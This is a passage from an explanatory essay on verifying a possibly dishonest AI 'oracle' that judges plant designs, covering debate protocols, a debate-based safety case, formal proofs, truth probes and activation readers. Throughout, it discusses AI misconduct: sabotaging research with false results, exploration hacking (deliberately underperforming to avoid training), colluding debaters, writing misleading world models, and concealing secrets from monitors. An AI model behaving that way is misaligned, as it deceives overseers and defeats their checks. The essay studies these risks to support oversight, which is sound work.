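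They did find remedies for other tricks. A debater might use an ambiguous word and decide later what it meant. To prevent this, developers can save a copy of the system at each statement and let the opponent question the copy, which has no record of the rest of the debate. Counting wins can also reward overconfidence. Suppose an honest debater says that a plant has a 98% chance of running safely and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the forecast closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored the debaters by a proper scoring rule instead.

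### Writing everything out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which one side's payoff is the probability that the judge decides for it, and the other side's is the probability that the judge doesn't. For the problems these debates cover, the side arguing for the correct answer has the larger expected payoff, even if its computing time is limited.

The drawback, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), is that the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. The attacker can then work through every step instead of guessing where the flaw is. This is practical for a case with 1,000 steps. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning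 is short. An oracle might recognise a dangerous mixture almost at once, while an explanation from principles that people accept would take billions of steps.

### Asking for estimates instead of objections

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose another protocol, which keeps the short path through a long argument. It replaces the attacker with an estimator, which doesn't have to find the false step:

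1. The prover says whether the plant is safe, and the estimator states a probability that it is. The prover earns more if the two agree.
2. The prover supports its answer with a few smaller claims, and the estimator says how likely each combination of them is to be true.
3. The prover can say that the estimator's earlier probability was too high or too low. It gains if the new estimates bear this out and loses if they point the other way.
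4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. When the claims are simple enough, a person judges the last one, and this judgement decides the final reward.

Suppose the prover defends a dangerous plant with the obfuscated argument. The estimator can say that exactly one of the 1,000 steps is false and that each has a 0.1% chance of being the false one. If the prover picks a step and says that 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.001 when the step is true and loses 0.999 when it is false. Its average gain is

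0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

The prover could profit only by knowing something about the steps that the estimator has missed.

A dishonest estimator could cast the same doubt on a true argument, so the theorem protects honest provers by requiring the argument to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if changing each supporting claim with a probability of at most *ε* changes the conclusion with a probability of at most *ρ* × *ε*. If any one of three barriers can prevent an explosion, the conclusion fails only when all three fail, so *ρ* is 1. If ten claims must all be true, *ρ* is 10, and a 10% doubt about each can make the conclusion certainly false.

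With *d* levels of smaller claims, the main theorem has two parts:

- **An honest prover can win.** If it can correctly answer every question that its argument raises, and the argument is *ρ*-stable, its expected reward is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does. This holds for all but a small share of questions.
- **A dishonest prover can't win on average.** For any prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computing and limits the prover's average reward to its rate of correct answers divided by *ρ*^(*d*+1), plus a small margin *η*.

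Developers can look at the prover's average reward to see whether training has worked. If the prover can find only unstable arguments, it loses even when it is right, and a good plant may go unbuilt. An estimator can still defeat a false argument even if it is unstable.

This requirement is hard to meet for safety arguments, which often consist of long lists of claims that must all be true. If the defender arranges 1,000 such claims in pairs over ten levels, *ρ* is 2 and the guaranteed honest reward is only 1/2,048. The margin *η* has to be smaller than that. The estimator's computing grows with 1/*η*², which is then more than four million, so checking all 1,000 claims would take less work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise to save work only for arguments that are much more stable than this. The argument for a plant with several independent barriers against each danger might be stable enough.

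A second theorem covers training in which the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator then finds its best reply. If the prover does about as well as it can under these rules, it answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5*ε*, where *ε* is a tolerance for error. The theorem also requires that the share of questions without a stable argument that the prover understands be smaller than *ε*. For *ε* = 1%, this guarantees more than 95% correct answers. But an oracle could meet that guarantee while calling all 30 plants with hidden flaws safe, because it could still judge 97% of the designs correctly. To rule out more than one error in 1,000, *ε* would have to be 0.02%.

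Both theorems also treat human judgement of the final claims as the ground truth. If people misjudge the claim about the by-product, the answer defined as correct is wrong too. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from how an earlier version defined stability.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one at the UK's AI Security Institute for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The danger they consider is that the AI sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. They define honesty as giving correct answers, which is closer to what we have been calling truthfulness. Their argument depends on four claims:

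1. Training has found strategies for the debate that neither side could improve much.
2. With such strategies, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. This fraction stays small in use, because developers continue the training on new questions.
4. A system that is wrong this rarely cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if a system deliberately avoids a good strategy, which researchers call exploration hacking. In the plant debates, the attacker might never mention by-products. Training can't reward an argument the attacker never tries, so the attacker would keep avoiding the subject. One possible test is to train the attacker further while keeping the defender fixed. If the defender's reward hardly falls, there were probably no strong counterarguments left to find. But this test also fails if the attacker keeps avoiding those arguments during the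 extra training. Buhl and colleagues list several other ideas and say that nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

The second claim needs a protocol that obfuscated arguments can't defeat. For this, Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished. The claim also needs human judges whose errors are mostly random, since a shared bias would not average out. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest requirements to meet. They add that some truths may have no convincing step-by-step argument, because experts know them only from long experience with similar cases.

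For the third claim, developers would run a debate on every answer the system gives in use and regularly retrain it on the results. The system would then face the same incentives as in training, even if the questions changed. For the most important reports, developers would repeat the debate several times and use a report only if it won every time. Repetition works well against chance errors, but a false report that wins because no judge knows about a by-product will win every time.

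The fourth claim requires low stakes, meaning that the harm one wrong decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Buhl and colleagues chose a setting where they think this is plausible. The AI works for perhaps 12 hours in a sealed data centre and sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. Because they don't know which errors the judges would miss, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible. Even then, a few bad papers might do little damage before the next retraining.

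One wrong verdict on a plant can do much more harm. Suppose again that a failure does 99 times as much harm as a working plant does good. With an error rate of 1%, an oracle could wrongly pass ten of the dangerous designs. If people built those ten along with the 900 sound plants, and all ten eventually failed, the failures would do as much harm as 990 working plants do good, outweighing the benefit of the 900. With an engineered organism or a powerful AI, the first wrong "safe" verdict might cause harm that retraining the oracle would not undo. If the debate had also reached the wrong verdict, people might not know there was anything to correct.

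Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the third claim also fails when stakes are high. Developers would then need assurance from the start that the system won't behave differently in use, because correcting it along the way would be too risky. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind, even when stakes are low.

### Do judges find the real flaw?

Most experiments on debate count how often judges reach the right verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether a model that rejects a flawed answer can say what is wrong with it. Experts marked the errors in long solutions to difficult problems. Models from 2024 and 2025 then judged each solution and explained any error they found, and another model compared their explanations with the experts'.

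The table gives the best model's result on each task. The first score, F1, measures how well the model recognises sound solutions without accepting flawed ones, and its maximum is 1. In the last two rows, the model judged somebody else's argument about a program.

| Material | Telling sound from flawed (F1) | Model names the real flaw | Human expert names the real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
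| Advanced science questions | 0.80 | 69% | not measured |
| Questions about mathematical theorems | 0.87 | 87% | not measured |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but a wrong reason | not measured | 40% | 26% |

The last row is the most worrying for debate. An attacker might correctly call a plant dangerous but blame a relief valve that works. If the reviewers believed this, they would reward the attacker for a false statement. Engineers might then replace the valve and leave the real flaw in the design. In a similar situation, the best model identified the mistake in the argument only 40% of the time.

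These results are limited because the models worked alone and did not judge debates. The medical comparison also used only one clinician, and the experts often disagreed about how to describe an error, so some of the low scores may reflect unclear standards. Recchia and colleagues did find that a model that detects errors well doesn't always explain them well. For example, GPT-4o detected flawed science solutions about as well as stronger models but was worse at naming the flaws.

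### Weaker judges and stronger debaters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the results of such contests change as models become more capable. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and a system trying to defeat it, and let many pairs of models play. In their debates, the judge was the guard. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess, where the guard wins with probability

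1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)),

if its score in the game is *E*_G and its opponent's is *E*_H. They measured general ability separately, using ratings from a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, and on a fourth, ability made little difference for judges or debaters. The results are encouraging because the worry about debate is that clever systems will just become more persuasive.

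Engels and colleagues then estimated the chance of success for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which supervises a still stronger one. They considered a total gap of 400 points in general ability, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times in eleven. The estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, the highest of the four games they studied, and 10.0% for a game in which a model hid a backdoor in a program and the guard had to notice it. The estimates were lower for stronger systems.

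They assumed that the two debaters would really oppose each other. Two copies of one oracle might instead collude by discussing only the dangers that reviewers can already see. The same kind of collusion threatens peer prediction.

Buhl and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with human and AI judges. Debate improved the judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but largely did not when debaters and judges had similar information. The plant reviewers are in this harder position because they have the same drawings as the oracle.

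Irving and colleagues' original experiment also gave the debaters information the judge lacked. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in total to a judge that recognised digits but saw only those pixels. From six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, the honest program won on 88.9% of the pictures, where a win meant beating all nine possible wrong answers. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

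The liar had to name its digit before revealing any pixels. Without this rule, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This is a good reason to make the oracle commit to a definite account of the plant before anyone attacks it. The programs also couldn't lie about the pixels. In a debate about a plant, the reviewer can look at the drawings in the same way, but many claims about chemistry have nothing comparable to look at.

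### Arguing for both answers

People can test a format for arguments without knowing which answers are right. One proposal is to ask a system for its most convincing argument that a plant is safe and, separately, its most convincing argument that the same plant is dangerous. Different reviewers then judge the two arguments. If both arguments convince their reviewers, the format allows a system to argue successfully for something false. If this happened with 200 of the 1,000 designs, people would know the format had failed at least 200 times, even if they couldn't tell which argument was wrong in any of those cases.

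Developers could then tighten the rules until the system could no longer win on both sides. They might forbid ambiguous words, require a list of every assumption, or allow only a few standard forms of argument. Stricter rules would also exclude some true conclusions. The rules would probably work best in mathematics and programming, where people can define terms exactly, and less well for questions such as how tired operators behave at night.

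The test works only if the system tries equally hard on both sides. A system could deliberately argue badly for the false answer to keep a weak format in use, which is another form of exploration hacking. A format could also pass because reviewers side with whatever they already believe. In the plant example, reviewers who don't know about the by-product might always accept the argument for "safe" and always reject the argument for "dangerous". The system could then never win on both sides, so the format would pass even though the reviewers were wrong about all 30 plants.

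## Asking for a proof that a machine can check

Reviewers who already believe that a plant is safe may accept a bad argument that it is. People could rely less on their own judgement by asking the oracle for a formal proof, an argument written so precisely that a simple program can check every step. If the program accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, whatever the oracle's motives.

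### Why the author doesn't matter

A formal proof is a list of statements. Each one must be an axiom (a basic principle of mathematics), an assumption about the case at hand, or a consequence of earlier statements under a few fixed rules. The checking program checks each statement and rejects the proof if any of them is none of these. The result doesn't depend on how the oracle found the proof or how long that took.

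Many mathematicians write such proofs in a language called Lean, which has two features that a dishonest author could abuse. The keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a step unproved, and authors can also add axioms. An oracle could add the axiom "this plant is safe" and finish its proof in one line. A proof should therefore count only if Lean accepts it without "sorry" or added axioms. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes this standard. The checker might also have a fault, but the same small program checks every design, so it is practical to examine it closely and compare its results with those of a second checker.

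Proofs also help because safety is a claim about every possible sequence of events. Nobody could simulate all 1.1 trillion valve settings of the plant with 40 valves, but one proof can cover them all, just as algebra shows that (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*² for all numbers without testing any of them.

Machine-checkable proofs can help even against the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. A bank can't find the backdoor in its loan classifier, but it could demand a proof that the last few digits of an application never affect the decision. A company that had hidden a backdoor in those digits couldn't supply the proof, because the claim would be false.

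Requiring a proof protects against an oracle that calls a dangerous plant safe, but not against one that blocks a safe plant by falsely saying it found no proof. A missing proof doesn't show that a plant is dangerous, since the plant may be safe for reasons that are hard to prove.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

"This plant is safe" is not a statement that a program can check. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to turn such claims into mathematics. They are mainly concerned with AI systems that act in the world, but their proposal would also suit a plant. It has three parts:

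- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system affects the world, including what people are uncertain about.
- **Specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that produces a guarantee, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof that covers every input, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate of that limit that converges with more computation. They also require the model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate danger rather than underestimate it. Ideally, the public would deliberate about how much risk the specification should allow.

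Since 2024, AI systems have become much better at writing formal proofs. Progress on world models is harder to judge. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which AI agents learned models with a measurable "abstraction error", the gap between the simplified model and the environment it describes. If that error is small enough, a guarantee about the model also holds for the environment, with some margin. But the agents learn by interacting with their environment, which is impossible for a plant that hasn't been built. The paper presents a combination of learning and proof as a vision for future systems, so the full proposal is still some way off.

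### A relief valve

Suppose a reactor vessel has a rated pressure of 10 bar and a relief valve set to 8 bar. People want a proof that the valve opens before the pressure reaches 10 bar. The world model makes three assumptions:

1. The pressure starts below 8 bar.
2. It never rises faster than 0.5 bar per second.
3. The valve is fully open within two seconds of the pressure first reaching 8 bar, and stays open.

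To climb from 8 bar to 10 bar, the pressure needs at least

(10 − 8) / 0.5 = 4 seconds.

The valve takes at most two seconds to open, so it is open at least two seconds before the pressure could reach 10 bar. A program could check a formal version of this argument, and the result would cover every way the pressure might rise and fall under the three assumptions.

But the proof is about the model, not the real reactor. Suppose the real reactor forms the by-product from the debate example, and the extra heat makes the pressure rise three times as fast, at 1.5 bar per second. The pressure then climbs from 8 bar to 10 bar in 1.3 seconds, before the valve has fully opened. The program still accepts the proof, because the second assumption limits the rise to 0.5 bar per second.

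Corrosion would cause a different failure. The stress in the wall of a thin cylindrical vessel is

σ = *P* × *r* / *w*,

where *P* is the pressure, *r* the radius and *w* the thickness of the wall. If corrosion removes 15% of the wall, the stress at 8.5 bar is as high as it was at 10 bar when the vessel was new. Even at the assumed rate, the pressure gets from 8 bar to 8.5 bar in one second. Corrosion could also jam the valve, and then the third assumption would be false.

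The specification also has gaps, because each requirement covers only a harm that someone has thought of. It requires the valve to open, but not to release gas quickly enough, so a valve as narrow as a pencil could satisfy it while the vessel burst. If people instead required that the pressure never reach 10 bar, a plant could comply by venting poisonous gas over a nearby town. If they added a limit on toxic releases, the specification would still allow a plant that somebody could easily convert to make nerve gas.

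### Where proofs work now

Formal proofs work best for software and computer chips, because engineers build these to follow rules they have already written down. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and a machine that tried a billion billion pairs per second would need about ten trillion years to check them all. In 1994, a division fault in Intel's Pentium chip cost the company $475 million. By 2009, Intel had made formal proof the main check on the part of its Core i7 chip that carries out instructions.

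The best-known verified program is probably seL4, the core of an operating system. It had about 8,700 lines of code when researchers completed the first proof in 2009. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools. The researchers assumed that the hardware and the compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) worked correctly.

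The verified compiler CompCert shows the strengths and limits of a proof. Researchers at the University of Utah tested various compilers with random programs and reported more than 325 bugs. They spent six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no mistranslation in the parts its proof covers. But they did get it to produce instructions containing a number too large for the processor, because CompCert's formal description of the processor left out that limit. The valve proof leaves out corrosion in the same way.

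AI has made proofs much cheaper to write. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an unreleased model, which had also written a Lean proof of each. Finding all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of OpenAI's Sol model. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations for fluids can break down. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company said the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Writing proofs may no longer be the main obstacle for an oracle of this kind.

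### 722 manuscripts, some with proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest depended on written arguments that somebody had to read.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two needed. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the company revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error in the three withdrawn papers,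 but OpenAI says it found the issues in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

Lean would reject a step that relied on a wrong sign, however many pages of correct mathematics surrounded it. In a written argument, the error stays until a reader notices it, and there are few qualified readers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven notable and only one verified in Lean. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague couldn't make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems.

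OpenAI obtained the results by giving the model about 4,000 problems, which makes unchecked arguments riskier. Suppose the model wrote a convincing but false proof for one problem in 50. Anyone who chose which results to publish by how convincing they looked would keep all 80 false proofs. Someone who kept only results with Lean proofs would discard all 80, provided that the formal statements were right. The same applies to an oracle that writes safety arguments for 1,000 plants. Accepting persuasive reports would let through its convincing but false arguments, while requiring checked proofs would exclude them if the formal statements were right.

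We can't infer how many errors remain from the few found so far, because most of the manuscripts have had little scrutiny. But mathematicians can find an error in a written proof by reading it carefully, whereas the plant reviewers can't find a hidden flaw that way.

### What the theorem actually states

Even an accepted proof guarantees only its own formal statement, which may differ from what the accompanying report claims. Bastounis and colleagues gave the chatbot version of GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot wrote a correct proof with the right factors, so Lean accepted the theorem even though the original argument was wrong.

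They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. One lemma (a smaller result used in the main proof) bounds some derivatives of a function by using four more derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version uses five more, so it is a weaker claim, and its proof is different. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean proof can't show that the written proof is right, though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, OpenAI confirmed the mismatch, which the team noticed only after two weeks of detailed checking.

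For a safety verdict, the formal proof doesn't have to follow the oracle's original argument, because people only need the theorem. But it would be dangerous if the formal proof established a different theorem from the one the oracle reported. For example, the oracle might report that the valve opens in time at up to 1.2 bar per second but formally prove this only up to 0.5. The checker would accept the proof, and nothing would alert the reviewers to the difference.

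Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is in general harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, so none can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. People can still study one short statement until they are satisfied that it says what they mean.

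But a statement can be clear and still miss what people wanted. The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, written by an expert in 2000, includes a version in which an external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's solution uses a very contrived force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most specialists had in mind the equations without an external force, and that three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't work without one. The solution meets the official terms but leaves open the question that most specialists cared about. Specialists had 26 years to examine that description, far longer than reviewers would have for the specification of a new plant.

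### Whether a model can be good enough

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that nobody can model physical and biological systems well enough for such proofs to mean much. A reaction may depend on traces of an impurity, and an engineered organism can mutate and meet species that no biologist has described. Even the best equations leave things out. The Navier–Stokes equations, for example, treat a fluid as continuous, although it consists of separate particles. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* points out that a proof that the equations break down doesn't change how water moves in a pipe.

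Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model doesn't have to be exact if its errors overstate the danger. The valve proof holds for any rate below 1 bar per second, so engineers only need to be sure that the true rate is lower than that. The researchers also point to the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that imperfect models can make physical structures much safer. But engineers could study the bridges that fell, and they would have fewer chances to learn from failures of engineered organisms or powerful AI systems.

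More cautious assumptions in the model can also make the design more expensive. Suppose engineers allow for a pressure rise of 1.5 bar per second and a corroded vessel that can withstand only 8.5 bar. The pressure could rise by 3 bar in the two seconds the valve still needs, so the valve would have to be set below 5.5 bar. If the plant normally runs at 6 bar, the valve would open during ordinary operation. The engineers would have to pay for a faster valve or a stronger vessel, and they still wouldn't know whether an unknown by-product could raise the pressure faster than 1.5 bar per second.

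The defenders' other answer is to state a probability instead of claiming certainty. The total risk satisfies

P(harm) ≤ P(model is wrong) + P(harm if the model is right).

If the verifier limits the second term to one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the world model has left out something dangerous, the limit on the total is still about 1%, and a better proof would hardly change it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several world models and weighting them by how plausible they are. This helps if at least one of them includes the by-product, but if none does, the by-product adds nothing to the calculated risk.

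The critics seem right about organisms and unfamiliar chemistry, and the defenders seem right about plants built from well-understood parts. Suppose 10 of the 30 hidden flaws follow from known chemistry but involve too many interacting valves for reviewers to trace, and the other 20 depend on chemistry no human knows. If people write the model and the specification correctly, requiring a proof would stop all 10 designs with the first kind of flaw, because nobody could prove them safe. The oracle could still produce valid proofs for the other 20.

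### If the oracle writes the model

To catch those 20, people would need a model that includes the unknown chemistry, and the oracle is the obvious choice to write it. But the oracle could leave out the by-product, then prove that the plant is safe in the same imaginary world it used to pass the consistency checks. If people rewarded the oracle for every accepted proof, training would favour models in which little can go wrong.

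The oracle could even write a model that contradicts itself. The rules of logic allow a proof of anything from a contradiction. If the model says that the reactor is always below 100 degrees and always above 120, the checker will accept a proof that the plant is safe and also a proof that it is unsafe. Reviewers can guard against this by asking for an example of a run that satisfies all the assumptions, though that wouldn't expose a model that is consistent but describes the wrong plant.

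It is safer if people write the first version of the model and the specification, and the oracle can only add to them. An extra requirement can make a specification harder to meet but never easier. If the oracle adds a possible event to the model, such as a faster pressure rise, the proof has to cover that event too. A dishonest oracle could still block sound plants by adding imaginary dangers, or fail to mention the by-product, but it couldn't get approval for a plant that would have failed under the original version.

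People can also review much less than the whole argument. OpenAI's August results fill 249 pages (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026), but someone checking only whether the theorems are true can focus on the formal statements, the definitions they use and the list of axioms. For the relief valve, reviewers can focus on the specification and three assumptions. They can use laboratory measurements to check how fast the pressure rises, and test how quickly the valve opens. A second AI could look for real effects that the model omits, leaving reviewers a narrower dispute to judge than one about the whole plant.

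Reviewers may not learn much about the plant from the proof. OpenAI's written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is 166 pages long, and the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it "is not written for humans". Reviewers with a proof like this might know that a plant meets its specification, but not which small change to the design would make it fail. They could ask for a new proof after every change.

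No laboratory test can establish that the pressure will never rise faster than 0.5 bar per second. The reviewers could ask the oracle whether the model leaves out anything dangerous. An honest oracle would tell them about the by-product, but if a dishonest one answered "no", they would have no proof of that answer to check.

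## Reading the oracle's beliefs from its internal states

People might catch a false "no" by looking at what the oracle computed while producing it. Today's question-answering systems are neural networks, which compute long lists of numbers called activations for each word they read or write. Whoever runs the oracle can record them all. If reviewers could tell from these numbers that the oracle expects a plant to explode, they could compare that with its verdict of "safe" and test its honesty directly, without understanding the chemistry.

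### Fitting a truth probe

The simplest instrument is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To make one for truth, researchers go through four steps:

1. They collect statements with known answers, such as "Chlorine is poisonous" and "Chlorine is harmless".
2. They run each statement through the network and record the activations at one layer, often at the last word. This gives a list of thousands of numbers, **h**.
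3. They look for a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* that separate the true statements from the false ones. Each statement gets a score *s* = **w** · **h** + *b*, the weighted sum of its activations plus the constant. The probe turns the score into a probability of truth, 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), and the researchers choose the weights that make the known labels as probable as possible.
4. They run a new statement through the network, such as "This plant will have no serious failure within forty years", and compute its score.

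The result is the probe's confidence in classifying the statement as true, which may differ from the oracle's own estimate of the risk. If every training statement was plainly true or plainly false, the probe was trained on no examples of intermediate risks, such as 40%.

A lie detector uses the same method with different labels. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) wrote instructions containing several facts for an AI assistant, such as that an app had recommended unsuitable material to children. A user then asked whether anything unusual had happened, and one answer admitted the problem while another denied it. They fitted a probe to 5% of about 65,000 such pairs. At its strictest setting, with practically no false alarms, the probe caught about 35% of the lies. At a setting that flagged a quarter of the honest answers, it caught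 99.8%. In earlier work that they review, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones.

If a detector as good as the earlier ones checked the 1,000 plant verdicts, and the oracle lied about the 30 hidden flaws, the detector would catch 28 or 29 of the lies and raise about ten false alarms. Roughly three alarms in four would be real. This would nearly solve the reviewers' problem, but the figures come from lies that researchers had already labelled. A probe trained on labels has the same ambiguity as the reporter in the SmartVault, because the direction it finds in the activations may correspond to "true" or to "what educated people accept".

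### Asking another model what the activations mean

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in words. Each model starts as a copy of the one whose activations it interprets. The training used about a million examples, in which the models saw the activations but not the text behind them. They had to answer questions about hidden instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about the text, or predict the words just before or after the recorded activations.

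Karvonen and colleagues tested the readers on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. A reader named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of interpreting activations. Another model followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, and there the reader scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. These are real gains, since the readers had never trained on activations from a model with a secret, but the reader still got the secret word wrong about four times in five. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that used no activations did better than the reader. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their readers often guess wrongly and will answer even when they have little evidence.

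Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, got much worse results on other tasks. They asked a reader what number a model was about to give as the answer to an arithmetic problem, and it kept answering "10" or "12", whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. They also gave a model puzzles in two versions, one complete and one with information missing, and recorded its activations on phrases that appeared word for word in its reasoning about both. The reader classified the two versions the same way in 53 of 54 comparisons, although the model lacked information in only one of them. In another test, about half of the reader's answers were too vague to be wrong.

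They think many apparent successes come from what they call text inversion, in which a reader that has learned to reconstruct nearby words answers from those words, as anybody with the transcript could. A reader can also answer from its own knowledge. When they asked about topics that some Chinese models lie about, a reader without activations did at least as well as one with them. In the case of the plants, a reader copied from the oracle would know the same chemistry, so it might mention the dangerous by-product without having found it in the activations. The warning would be useful to the reviewers, but it wouldn't help them tell whether the oracle had lied.

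Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training and made their readers' answers less vague, but the answers are still often made up. They partly fixed this with little effort by asking the same question ten times and keeping the answer only if at least eight replies agreed. On the secret words, 94.3% of the kept answers were correct, up from 46.6% without the filter, but only 19.4% of cases produced enough agreement. At those rates, reviewers would get a usable answer about six of the 30 plants.

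Bauer and colleagues also dispute one of the negative results. When they asked a reader whether a model was being sycophantic (changing its answer to please the user), the reader nearly always answered "No", so it was right only half the time. But when they compared a random sycophantic case with a random non-sycophantic one, the reader gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic case 83% of the time. This is a good reason to measure those probabilities as well as the reader's answers. It doesn't fully explain the earlier negative result, though, because Jakkli and colleagues had already measured how often a reader ranked such pairs correctly and got at most 60%.

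What a reader detects also depends on the model it was built from. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues built readers from small models that already had an odd trait, such as a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. The reader built from the Italian-food model rarely detected that preference in related models, but it did detect the submarine fixation. They tentatively suggest that the reader learned to ignore the food preference because it was present in every training example and no correct answer mentioned it. If the oracle had learned to conceal design flaws gradually throughout its training, there might be no earlier honest version from which to build a reader.

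### Explanations scored against the activations

All these readers learned from questions with known answers. Other researchers have avoided needing known answers by scoring an explanation on how well it predicts the activations. One explainer trained this way, with 8 billion parameters, was better than the much larger GPT-4 at describing which inputs activate a given unit of a network. So a specialised model can be good at this work without being as capable as the system it helps people inspect.

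Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this with whole sentences. One network turns a list of activations **h** into a short text, and a second network tries to recover the activations from the text alone. If its reconstruction is **ĥ**, the pair trains to reduce

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²,

the squared distance between the two. The texts preserved enough to recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

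In one case, the researchers came close to comparing a statement with a belief. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a calculator tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations indicated that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and a separate method confirmed this. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only where the model wrote the misreported number. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone. Its answer to the sum was correct, so checking it against the facts would have revealed no error.

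The explanations often contain false details about the text the model was processing. Claims about the text's general theme are more reliable, as are claims that recur over several neighbouring words. People can find these errors by checking the text, but they have nothing to check a claim about the model's beliefs against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that some information in the activations may be impossible to put into words. An oracle's unfamiliar theory of chemistry seems a likely example.

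### What would count as a belief

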